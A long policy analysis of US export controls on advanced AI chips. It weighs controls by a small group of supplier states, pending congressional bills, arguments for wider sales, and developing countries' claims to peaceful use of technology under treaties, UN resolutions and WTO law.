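Speed is the most practical reason. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can usually add items to its list only once a year, and that a new entry can take up to three years even when the process goes well. By contrast, Nvidia announced the A800 about a month after the October 2022 rule. A control that arrived three years late would apply to outdated chips.

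Consultation also gives buyers advance notice of controls. Chinese companies stockpiled high-bandwidth memory from Samsung in 2024 while Washington was still preparing its controls on it. A proposal that dozens of foreign ministries had to review would leak sooner and give buyers more time to stockpile.

A small group of supplier states can also share intelligence more easily. To judge whether a trading company in Singapore is a front, officials may need intercepted messages or a source inside the firm. They will share these with only a few close partners, if anyone. A larger group would have to decide with less evidence or reveal the source to governments that might pass the name on.

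The final reason to let a few supplier states set the controls is that the restricted states would veto the controls if they had a vote. CSIS considers consensus at Wassenaar on anything geopolitical unfeasible because Russia is a member.

This argument still requires the United States to work with other suppliers. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Biden, said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. The argument therefore implies that the group should include every government that could supply a substitute, and no others. CSIS's list of chokepoints suggests that these are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, as well as the United States. Adding any other government would give the group no more supply to withhold, and would create one more possible leak or veto.

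A small group can also loosen controls quickly. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, reversed itself a few months later, and announced in December that it would allow sales of the much more powerful H200. A larger group working by consensus would have been slower both to tighten the rules and to relax them. Supporters of tight controls have spent 2026 asking Congress to limit how quickly the administration can make such changes.

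### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in April by senators from both parties, would cover the data center chips already on the American list and add a test for memory speed that would catch the H20. BIS would have to send the licence application to two congressional committees and wait 30 days before approving a sale of any covered chip to a company based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or to a company owned by one. It would also have to certify that the buyer does not and will not support its country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and explain how the licence conditions deal with any policy of military-civil fusion.

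BIS would have to refuse every application for the more powerful group, the "restricted" chips. These start at a TPP of 21,000, which covers Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The group also includes any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026 that meets the ordinary performance thresholds, so that companies can't keep designing new products for China. But the H20 falls just under those thresholds, so a new chip with identical specifications would escape automatic refusal, though it would still need a licence and notice to Congress.

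The 30-day wait comes from the law on arms sales, which has worked this way since 1976. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group allied with FDD, the House version would let Congress block a licence within the 30 days by passing a joint resolution. The April Senate text requires the notice but does not provide for such a resolution. The difference may matter less than it seems. According to Khawam, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales, and none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto them. Congress gets its influence from private talks before the formal notice, and Khawam doubts that an administration opposed to the bill would hold them.

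### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), introduced in the U.S. Senate by the Republican Tom Cotton, addresses smuggling. Within 180 days of becoming law, it would require every listed chip to have a way to verify its location before it leaves the United States or moves between or within foreign countries. Licensed exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce Department would also study stronger measures, such as checking what a chip is computing or changing how a stolen chip works, and could later require them.

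The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) lists several acceptable ways to verify a chip's location, including on-site audits and "ping-based" checks. In a ping check, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was in or near Malaysia and not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply but not speed it up, so the remaining way to cheat is to extract the key from the chip.

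The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the added features could give hackers a new way in. Technology companies also fear for their reputation. Their trade associations wrote to Congress in September 2026 that even the impression of growing American government control over the products would make foreign buyers stop trusting them. The bill's supporters expect those buyers to benefit somewhat. Its text suggests that if officials can see where chips are, they can approve larger shipments to friendly countries with less delay.

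Location checks can't show who is using a chip over a network. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes a separate proposal from June 2026. The proposal would make American cloud companies verify whether certain foreign customers were training models in data centers inside the United States, which the November rule does not cover.

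### Where the two bills stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 and its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March. Sponsors then worked to attach both to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They could still be removed before the bill passes. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House successfully lobbied to remove a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the final text.

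In July, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the defense bill over the war in Iran, and the House passed its own by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The chip measures regained momentum in early December, when senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about possible smuggling through Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. Huang denied sharing sensitive information, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

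On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released a final text of more than 4,000 pages. It includes both acts and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). As of December 9, the House had not voted on it, though a vote was possible that week. The Senate would then have to pass the same text and the president sign it.

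The final version seems to differ from the April one in at least one important way. According to McGuire in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), it would ban Blackwell exports to China for the next 18 months, whereas the April text set no end date. McGuire added that it would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access, which would put into law something the department can now undo by itself.

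### Staying ahead as an aim

Officials have often justified the controls as a way to preserve the US technological lead, a reason that has little to do with weapons. In December 2023 Raimondo said that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Jake Sullivan called for "as large of a lead as possible" just before the first chip rule. Critics conclude that Washington is protecting its position and using the language of non-proliferation to justify it.

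Whether officials should approve a sale can depend on which of the two aims the controls serve. Suppose a hospital group in Shanghai wanted 500 chips to read scans and agreed to have American inspectors in its server room permanently. Officials would have good reason to approve the sale if the purpose were to keep AI out of weapons. But if the purpose is to stay ahead of China, they should refuse, because the chips would make China better at AI whatever the hospital did with them.

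The April text of the AI OVERWATCH Act contains both aims. Besides the certification on military use, BIS would have to certify that a sale would not harm the American lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power. Every chip sold to China adds to the Chinese total, so on a strict reading no official could certify a sale to China. The bill also requires a plan to "win the artificial intelligence race" and an assessment of how each sale would affect America's global market share.

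Supporters reply that the two aims can't be separated with a general-purpose technology. The same model weights can read scans and plan cyberattacks, so a supplier can't provide one ability and withhold the other. If dangerous abilities appear first in American laboratories, a lead of a year or two gives defenders time to prepare before others have them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", which would make refusing to sell them a matter of security rather than market share. Anthropic does compete with the Chinese companies that would get the chips, as Khawam notes of AI developers in general, but a commercial motive doesn't reduce the danger.

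American regulators have relied on a similar link between advanced chips and weapons of mass destruction. A long-standing rule forbids Americans to help with such weapons abroad. In October 2022, BIS applied it to work on advanced Chinese chip plants because it judged that such work "could involve 'support'" for those weapons. CSIS calls this judgment novel.

The reply justifies some of what the camp wants. A lead can serve non-proliferation if it covers the most dangerous capabilities and if someone uses the time to prepare for others acquiring them. The reply doesn't justify seeking the largest possible lead in everything, or counting market share. Congress could bring the AI OVERWATCH Act closer to non-proliferation by keeping the certification on military use and deleting the one on total computing power. The hospital in Shanghai could then at least argue for access to the chips.

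## The case for selling chips more widely

Most people who want to sell more chips want the United States to lead in AI, as their opponents do, but they think broad controls work against that aim. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators in December that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

### Revenue, rivals and influence

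Designing a new generation of chips costs billions of dollars before the first sale, and revenue from the current generation pays for it. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues that the American market alone is too small to support this spending. Huang estimates that the Chinese market, which Nvidia has left, is worth about $100 billion a year.

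So far the controls have not left Nvidia short of money. Its revenue rose from $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to about $130 billion two years later, because chips were scarce and customers outside China bought nearly everything it could supply. The argument that controls cost American companies revenue would be stronger if the AI boom slowed, and it is already stronger for products with no other buyer. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss when the government restricted the H20, a chip it had designed for China. American makers of chipmaking machines are also exposed. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Paul Triolo, a partner at a consulting firm that advises companies on China, cites a 2024 New York Fed study which found that export controls impose significant costs on the companies whose technology they protect.

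The second argument is that a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. Its orders bring Huawei revenue, and its engineers find the faults in Huawei's products. In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, Steinfeld accepts Washington's goals but concludes that the controls risk defeating them by giving Chinese firms and officials more reason to invest at home.

According to ITIF's own figures, though, the Chinese government put 139 billion yuan into its chip industry in 2014 and another 204 billion in 2019, so Beijing already wanted independence from American suppliers well before the October 2022 controls. The controls probably did more to change the behavior of private buyers. A state fund can build a factory, but Alibaba had little reason to choose a domestic chip while it could get a better American one.

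The third argument is that selling chips to China gives the United States influence there. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes time and skilled staff. Huang points out that nearly half the world's AI developers are in China. If they use American chips, the tools they publish will tend to work best on American chips. The Chinese government would also have something to lose in a dispute with Washington.

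### Selling to everyone except the military

ITIF would bar sales to the Chinese military but calls cutting off the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". It would keep the controls on chipmaking machines, arguing that "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." A few companies sell these machines in small numbers, and each machine makes chips for years. Under this policy, Chinese firms would have trouble making the best chips and less reason to try, since they could buy them.

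Military users are hard to identify. As supporters of tight controls argue, no one outside China can reliably check where a civilian buyer's chips end up, and ITIF proposes no way to do it. American officials don't even agree on which buyers are civilian. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

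Triolo thinks the military worry is exaggerated. In early 2026, Triolo found no evidence that any army had gained a decisive new capability from an advanced generative model, and noted that the AI companies openly working with their country's armed forces were American. Supporters of controls want to act before such a capability exists, so its absence doesn't refute them, but it does mean that their case depends on a forecast.

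### Selling chips a generation behind

Before 2022, American policy was to stay a couple of chip generations ahead of China, an approach known as the sliding scale. President Trump partly revived it in December 2025 by agreeing to H200 sales. According to Triolo, Huang and the White House adviser David Sacks persuaded the president, partly because the H200 was already more than 18 months behind the best chips. In theory, Chinese companies would prefer such a chip to Huawei's but couldn't use it to overtake American developers. Sacks and others spoke of keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

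BIS gave a more formal account in the January 2026 rule, which made such sales possible under conditions. In the preamble (Federal Register, 2026), it cited "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and said the conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. BIS did not estimate how much Chinese demand the sales would draw away from Huawei, though the policy's value depends on this.

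Opponents can answer that buyers make up for slower chips by buying more of them. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so the 580,000 licensed H200s equal roughly 255,000 B200s in raw processing power. The H200s would need more electricity and more connections between chips than the B200s, but they could still train large models.

In July 2026 the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of those chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia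 still forecast no data center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation there in a single quarter and stopped shipping them in November (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

The slow start exposes a weakness in the plan, which works only if Beijing lets Chinese companies become dependent on American chips. Chinese officials heard the talk of addiction, and Triolo believes they probably told companies not to buy the earlier H20. Beijing can let in enough American chips to ease a shortage while reserving most of the market for domestic suppliers. Washington would then have helped Chinese AI developers without hurting Huawei much. The small early deliveries are also evidence against the opponents' most alarming predictions, at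 least for the first half of 2026.

### The government's share

The administration also took a share of the proceeds. Nvidia and AMD agreed in 2025 to give it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including the H20. Huang told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50 percent for the H200, that he himself proposed 15, and that they settled on 25. On $2.4 billion of sales, 25 percent would be $600 million.

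Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the payment as a tariff, which the government could collect because the chips passed through the United States on their way to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips took that route. The January rule requires testing in the United States, but its preamble doesn't mention the payment.

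According to Huang, Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States". The 25 percent fee gives officials a reason to decide that a sale is safe, though taking part of the profit for taxpayers does no obvious harm if they have already decided that it is. The fee doesn't change what a chip can do, so it can't make a dangerous sale acceptable. Asked about the much more powerful Blackwell chips, Huang said Nvidia would "of course comply" with a request for the same share. Trump has also said he has thought about the government taking a stake in Nvidia, which would make the government part-owner of a company whose exports it licenses.

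Members of both parties have objected. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said of the H20 deal, "Chip export controls aren't bargaining chips." At a Senate hearing in December 2026, the Republican chairman Tim Scott called it "deeply disturbing" when profit comes before national security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

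Trading controls for concessions raises a similar problem. Washington suspended the affiliates rule as part of a truce in which China suspended some of its own controls on rare earths, metals that go into magnets and weapons. When governments bargain over security in arms control treaties, each side usually gives up weapons that threaten the other. Here the United States relaxed a rule about Chinese companies in return for minerals. Beijing now has reason to think that new pressure will win further relaxations. The Netherlands and Japan, which Washington has asked to give up sales for the sake of security, may also wonder why they should do so if Washington is willing to trade away its own controls.

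### "Small yard, high fence"

Jake Sullivan described the Biden administration's policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of technologies. Triolo argues that the policy was never that narrow, because officials treated chips, AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and green technology as matters of national security, which brought whole supply chains into its scope.

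The controls then grew. When Nvidia designed chips just below a threshold, BIS tightened it. The first rules already covered memory plants and chipmaking machines, and BIS later added high-bandwidth memory and more countries. Since 2022 it has also put more than a thousand Chinese firms on the Entity List. The controls also grew where BIS left a threshold unchanged. The October 2022 rule treated 16- and 14-nanometer processors as advanced, though leading factories were already making newer 7- and 5-nanometer ones. As the industry advances, a fixed threshold like this covers more and more ordinary production.

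Triolo's main example of the damage from export controls is memory chips. Chinese memory plants that couldn't buy American machines became places for Chinese toolmakers to test and improve their own. The American engineers who had to leave Chinese plants can no longer see what those plants are doing. The controls also held back expansion in China by Korean and Chinese memory makers, just as AI data centers were making memory scarce worldwide.

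Triolo also blames the chip controls for China's decision on April 4, 2025 to require licences for exports of seven rare earths and magnets made from them. This is only partly convincing, because Trump had announced sweeping tariffs two days earlier. The connection is stronger for China's wider controls of October 9, which followed the affiliates rule by less than two weeks.

Triolo would lift every control on memory and update the remaining thresholds regularly. Controls on AI chips would start at Nvidia's Rubin or Feynman generation, and controls on manufacturing at 3 or 2 nanometers. Rubin comes after Blackwell, so a threshold at Rubin would let China buy Blackwell chips. A threshold at Feynman, which is not due until 2028, would let it buy every AI chip now on sale. Triolo goes much further than ITIF, which praised the controls on machines.

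A defender of the controls can reply that their scope grew because the first rules were easy to get around, as Nvidia showed with the A800. Using the industry's definition of "advanced", which means new, is also a problem. If a certain number of H200s can train a model that helps someone make a lethal virus, they can still do so after Nvidia releases a faster chip. A sliding scale makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead, because then only the gap matters. For non-proliferation, the threshold should move when defences improve or when the chips become too common to control. Supercomputers reached that second point in the 1990s, when ordinary desktop machines overtook the US limits, but H200s are nowhere near as common.

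Triolo makes a stronger point in complaining that no one weighed the costs and benefits of the October 2022 controls before imposing them. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, examines a test in the 2018 export control act that covers much of what a cost-benefit study would need. Under the test, officials consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how a control would affect American development of it, and whether the control would limit its spread. Cremean finds that controls on AI hardware bring limited benefits even when officials carry them out efficiently. The test applies when officials identify "emerging and foundational" technologies, but BIS cited other sections of the act as its authority for the January 2026 rule.

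### Promoting American AI abroad

A government can favor wider sales without selling more to China. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a program for groups of American companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications, with government help on financing. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was committed to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" even when it restricted rented chips in November 2026.

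The first supplier in a new market has a lasting advantage, because local engineers learn its tools and later projects build on its equipment. ITIF hopes that growth in Africa, Europe, Southeast Asia and the Americas will make American technology companies far less reliant on China within a decade. It therefore objected strongly to the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to 120 countries, including India, Israel and Singapore.

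Chips sold to friendly countries may end up serving Chinese companies. Scott told the December hearing of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The new licence requirements reduce this risk, but they make American chips harder to buy in the markets the export program is meant to win.

Washington has influence over a country that runs on American chips because it can withhold the next shipment, but that power may also put buyers off. A government that saw Malaysia and Brazil face new licence requirements in November 2026 has good reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve. Triolo doubts that American companies will dominate these markets in any case, and expects some developing countries to prefer Chinese models. Triolo sees no strategic threat in this and thinks American programs abroad should include Chinese products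 where they suit the buyer.

### Who would set the thresholds

Most of these proposals would make it easier for a Malaysian company to buy chips, but the Malaysian government would still have no part in the decision. Triolo would consult a standing panel of industry experts, coordinate with supplier states such as Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, and talk to Beijing about the scope of controls, but gives no role to countries that only buy chips. ITIF says the effort should "engage and deliver benefits for allies", but this would not give them a vote.

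Huang's principles would give recipient states even less say. The United States would always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang also accepts the need for strong licensing rules on advanced chips, and told the Senate that "the U.S. government sets policy". Recipient states' access to chips would still depend on who had most recently persuaded the president.

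## The case from the right to peaceful use of science and technology

Many governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America claim that they are entitled to advanced technology for civilian use, whether or not the United States gains from selling it. The strongest form of their argument is that the treaties against weapons of mass destruction are bargains in which most countries gave up the weapons and the countries with the technology promised in return to share its peaceful uses. On this view, a supplier may insist on checks against misuse, but it may not deny the technology to a whole country because someone there might misuse it, still less because the supplier wants to stay ahead. If advanced chips need non-proliferation controls, the argument goes, the same bargain should apply to them.

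### What the treaties promise

The bargain is clearest in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, and every other country that joins renounces nuclear weapons. Under Article IV, all parties have an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. They also undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for developing areas. To exercise the right, a country must keep its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It must also accept safeguards (inspections and technical checks that show a peaceful supply is not going into weapons) before anyone may send it nuclear material or the specialized equipment for producing it.

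Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention (1972) repeats much of this wording for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins. Parties also agree to carry out the convention in a way that avoids hampering each other's economic or technological development. In return, they may not help anyone make biological weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, so a country that exports a fermenter has to judge for itself whether the buyer will use it to make vaccines or anthrax.

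Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) is the most specific about trade. Parties agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that impede peaceful trade in chemicals and are incompatible with their obligations under the convention. They also agree to review their own trade rules for consistency with the convention. Under the convention, inspectors visit chemical plants, and parties may trade the most dangerous chemicals only with each other and only for a few purposes, such as medical research.

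None of the three treaties obliges a state to transfer technology (SIPRI, 2024), and all of them set requirements that an importing state must meet first. Countries have kept the promise mainly through assistance programs. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs a technical cooperation program, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons helps developing countries develop peaceful uses of chemistry, and a small UN office matches requests for biological assistance with offers.

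None of the treaties mentions AI chips either. A laboratory that needed GPUs to design vaccines could perhaps claim them as "equipment" for peaceful biology under Article X, but a company that wanted the same GPUs for a translation service could not.

For most uses of AI, then, the treaties support the case only by analogy, and the analogy is incomplete. Malaysia has promised never to build nuclear weapons and lets inspectors check. It has made no comparable promise about AI, and no international inspectorate exists to verify one. Defenders of recipient states can fairly answer that nobody has offered these states such a bargain, so the United States can't fault them for not accepting one.

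Defenders of the chip rules make the analogy easier to draw when they call the rules non-proliferation, because the main non-proliferation treaties all protect peaceful use too. If they instead described the rules as part of a strategic rivalry with China, the treaties would be largely irrelevant, but the rules would lose whatever legitimacy they gain from the comparison.

### The human right to science

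Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) gives everyone the right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", whereas the weapons treaties give a right to governments. The Indonesian government has the first duty to uphold this right for a student in Jakarta. But the parties also recognize the benefits of international scientific cooperation, and elsewhere they agree to work towards the covenant's rights both on their own and through international assistance. They may limit those rights only by law, and only to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

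In 2020 the committee of independent experts that monitors the covenant published its interpretation of the right, General Comment 25. It discusses AI among the new technologies that could widen inequality, but does not discuss chips. It asks governments not to restrict the movement of people, goods and knowledge in science beyond the covenant's limits. A restriction also has to be proportionate, so a government with several ways to achieve its purpose should choose the one that interferes least with people's rights. If audits and location checks would stop diversion from a Malaysian data center as reliably as refusing the chips, the government should choose the audits and checks.

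This is probably the closest that human rights law comes to a test for chip controls, but it has little legal force for the United States, which signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are parties, so their controls are more open to challenge on this ground. Even they could dispute how much they owe people in other countries, and general comments are authoritative but not binding.

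It is also uncertain whether a right to the benefits of science includes a right to the hardware. A patient in Jakarta gets the same diagnosis whether the model runs in Jakarta or in Oregon. But the committee reads the right as covering participation in science as well as enjoyment of the results, and a researcher in Jakarta who wants to participate by training a new model needs access to many chips, owned or rented.

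### China's resolutions at the United Nations

China has tried to turn these scattered promises into a general principle. In the autumn of 2021 it brought a draft resolution to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The draft can't have been a response to the October 2022 chip rule, which came almost a year later, though the United States had already restricted Huawei. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 27 sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia, in *The 76th UNGA First Committee Adopted Resolution Promoting International Cooperation* (2021). The committee approved the draft narrowly, with 75 votes in favor, according to a UN press release, *First Committee Approves 60 Texts, Rejects 1*.

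The full Assembly then adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the official UN tally. Fewer than half of the Assembly's 193 members supported it. China brought back revised versions under the same title, and support rose to 94 votes in 2022 and 105 in 2024.

| | 2021 and 2022 | 2024 |
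|---|---|---|
| Who may join control arrangements | They should be "open to participation by all States" | They should be "inclusive, in line with their respective mandates" |
| What those arrangements should ensure | "No restrictions" on peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development | "No undue restrictions" on it |
| The complaint about exports | "Undue restrictions" persist | Restrictions are "undue and increasing" |
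| Unilateral measures | Not mentioned | Concern about those "that violate international law" |

The demand for open participation, if met, would have fundamentally changed the multilateral export control regimes. A country that other governments suspected of building chemical weapons could have joined the Australia Group, where members exchange information about such countries. The UN General Assembly's 2024 text allows each regime to keep its membership rules as long as it is "inclusive", a term the text does not define. The softer wording may have helped win over Brazil, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, which had abstained in 2022. China also sharpened the complaint about individual states in the 2024 version by adding a charge that they are trying to impose coercive measures through non-proliferation arrangements, though the text does not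 name the United States.

The UN General Assembly's 2021, 2022 and 2024 texts all describe a broader right than the treaties do. In the NPT, "inalienable" applies to a country's right to develop and use nuclear energy, and a separate clause covers the exchange of equipment. The Assembly joined the two, making the exchange itself an inalienable right. It also left out the limit to nuclear energy and gave the right to all states, whether or not they had joined any treaty. The 2021 sentence ended with "in accordance with relevant international obligations", but the 2022 and 2024 versions of the sentence omit those words.

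In all three versions, the Assembly kept an important condition, that no one should abuse the right to peaceful uses for proliferation. Proliferation here means the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. None of the versions mentions AI or chips.

The First Committee approved a fourth resolution at the end of October 2026. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the resolution calls for a stronger UN role and urges countries to avoid restrictions that conflict with their own international obligations. The Assembly adopted it on December 4, Beijing time. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, 万倩仪 and 曹嘉玥 (2026) report that ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed a "high" vote in favor, without giving the number. Guo connected the resolution to AI, saying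 the technology was advancing while the gap between rich and poor countries widened. He also condemned the abuse of export controls to build a "technological iron curtain".

### Who votes for them, and why

Countries split largely into suppliers and recipients in the 2024 committee vote, which China won 102 to 53 with 25 abstentions. The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany voted against. Taiwan, also a supplier, has no seat at the UN. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand voted in favor. Two years later, the United States chose these five countries for new licence requirements because of the risk of diversion.

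The committee also voted separately on the paragraph about "undue and increasing restrictions", and fewer countries supported it. The committee kept the paragraph by 87 votes to 53, with 22 abstentions. Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand voted to keep it, while Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained. These three seem to have supported the general principle but not the accusation. India voted against the paragraph and then abstained on the resolution as a whole.

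Many of these governments had grievances long before anyone restricted AI chips. SIPRI describes how the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has complained for years that trade restrictions obstruct the peaceful uses the treaties promised. The Group of 77, which represents developing countries in UN negotiations, also objects that bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency divide their resources unevenly between security work and development.

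Double standards have deepened the resentment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and later barred most nuclear trade with countries that did not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 2008 it made an exception for India, which had nuclear weapons and had never joined the NPT. Countries that had joined, renounced nuclear weapons and opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors could reasonably ask what they had gained. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found that divisions over peaceful uses, as well as disarmament, remained after the 2026 NPT review conference.

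China has its own reasons for promoting the resolutions. It is the main target of the chip controls, and many governments and commentators see its campaign as an attempt to delegitimize them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses* (2024), included protecting the rights of "all Member States" among the resolution's aims. Winning the votes of more than a hundred countries lets Beijing present its dispute with Washington as one between rich countries and everyone else. China's motives don't weaken Malaysia's complaint, but they are a reason not to assume that a vote for China's text is a vote for China to get H200s.

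Beijing also accepts that a supposedly peaceful program can have another purpose. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reports an October speech in which China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, defended developing countries' right to nuclear energy, then called for "strict constraint" on a country accumulating plutonium with "no credible civilian use". Li clearly meant Japan, whose civilian plutonium is under international safeguards. American officials reason about Chinese data centers in much the same way. They consider what the owner could do with a civilian stockpile and what they think it intends, and don't accept its word.

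### The complaint at the World Trade Organization

China has also used trade law, where the obligations are binding and cover chips like any other product. On December 12, 2022, it asked the United States for consultations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the first step in a formal dispute. Its complaint relied partly on two basic rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Governments generally may not ban or restrict exports except through taxes and similar charges, and they must treat every WTO member as well as they treat the most favored one. Requiring a licence for sales to China but not for sales to Germany seems to break both rules.

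The United States relies on the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a government take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including trade in goods "directly or indirectly" meant to supply a military establishment, and a time of war or "other emergency in international relations". American officials have long held that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. They told China that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge.

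WTO panels disagree. In 2019, a panel hearing Ukraine's complaint about Russian limits on goods in transit held that it could check whether one of the listed circumstances existed. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine plainly counted as an emergency. On December 9, 2022, three days before China's complaint, panels ruled against American steel and aluminum tariffs that Washington had also defended on security grounds, finding that the tensions it cited were not serious enough to be an emergency.

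The United States would have a better case on chips than it had on steel. It could argue that military-civil fusion means many Chinese purchases indirectly supply the military, or that its rivalry with China has become an emergency. A panel might accept either argument. The military supply argument would be harder to apply to the whole policy, because many of the affected buyers run shopping sites and video apps. China's lawyers could also use US statements about staying ahead against Washington.

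The dispute is unlikely to settle any of this. Two years after its request, China had not asked for a panel. If a panel ruled in China's favor, the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019 because Washington blocks new appointments. The unheard appeal would leave the ruling without legal effect, as happened when the United States appealed the steel rulings.

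Malaysia or Brazil could also bring a complaint about the November 2026 rule. Neither is a military rival of the United States, so Washington would find it harder to justify the rule under the exception. But either government would have to weigh the value of a ruling it probably couldn't enforce against the risk of annoying the country that approves its chip purchases.

### What the supplier states answer

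Supplier states reply first that General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. A resolution can help show that a customary rule exists if nearly all states support the resolution and act as though the rule binds them. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice declined to find a customary ban on using them, partly because many states had voted against the relevant resolutions or abstained. The peaceful uses resolutions have the same weakness, because the states opposing them include most of those that would have to supply the technology.

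The UN has also required export controls. Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges every state to control goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and unlike the Assembly's texts, it is binding. It doesn't require controls on AI chips, but it makes export controls hard to dismiss as illegitimate in principle.

Australia has made the most detailed case that shared controls help trade. It did so in a 2022 UN report that collected governments' views on the first resolution. After UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using chemical weapons, Australia restricted eight chemicals in August 1984, and 14 other countries imposed similar controls. Iraq's buyers used front companies and exploited the differences between national lists. In June 1985, 15 countries met to align their controls, and this meeting started the Australia Group.

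Australia argued that this cooperation makes officials more willing to approve sales. A licensing officer who can ask other members about an unfamiliar buyer has less reason to refuse when in doubt. If the group had to admit every state, including those seeking weapons, its members would share less information, and officers would refuse more legitimate sales. Australia also said there was no evidence that cooperation in the regimes had ever caused a member to deny an export for peaceful purposes.

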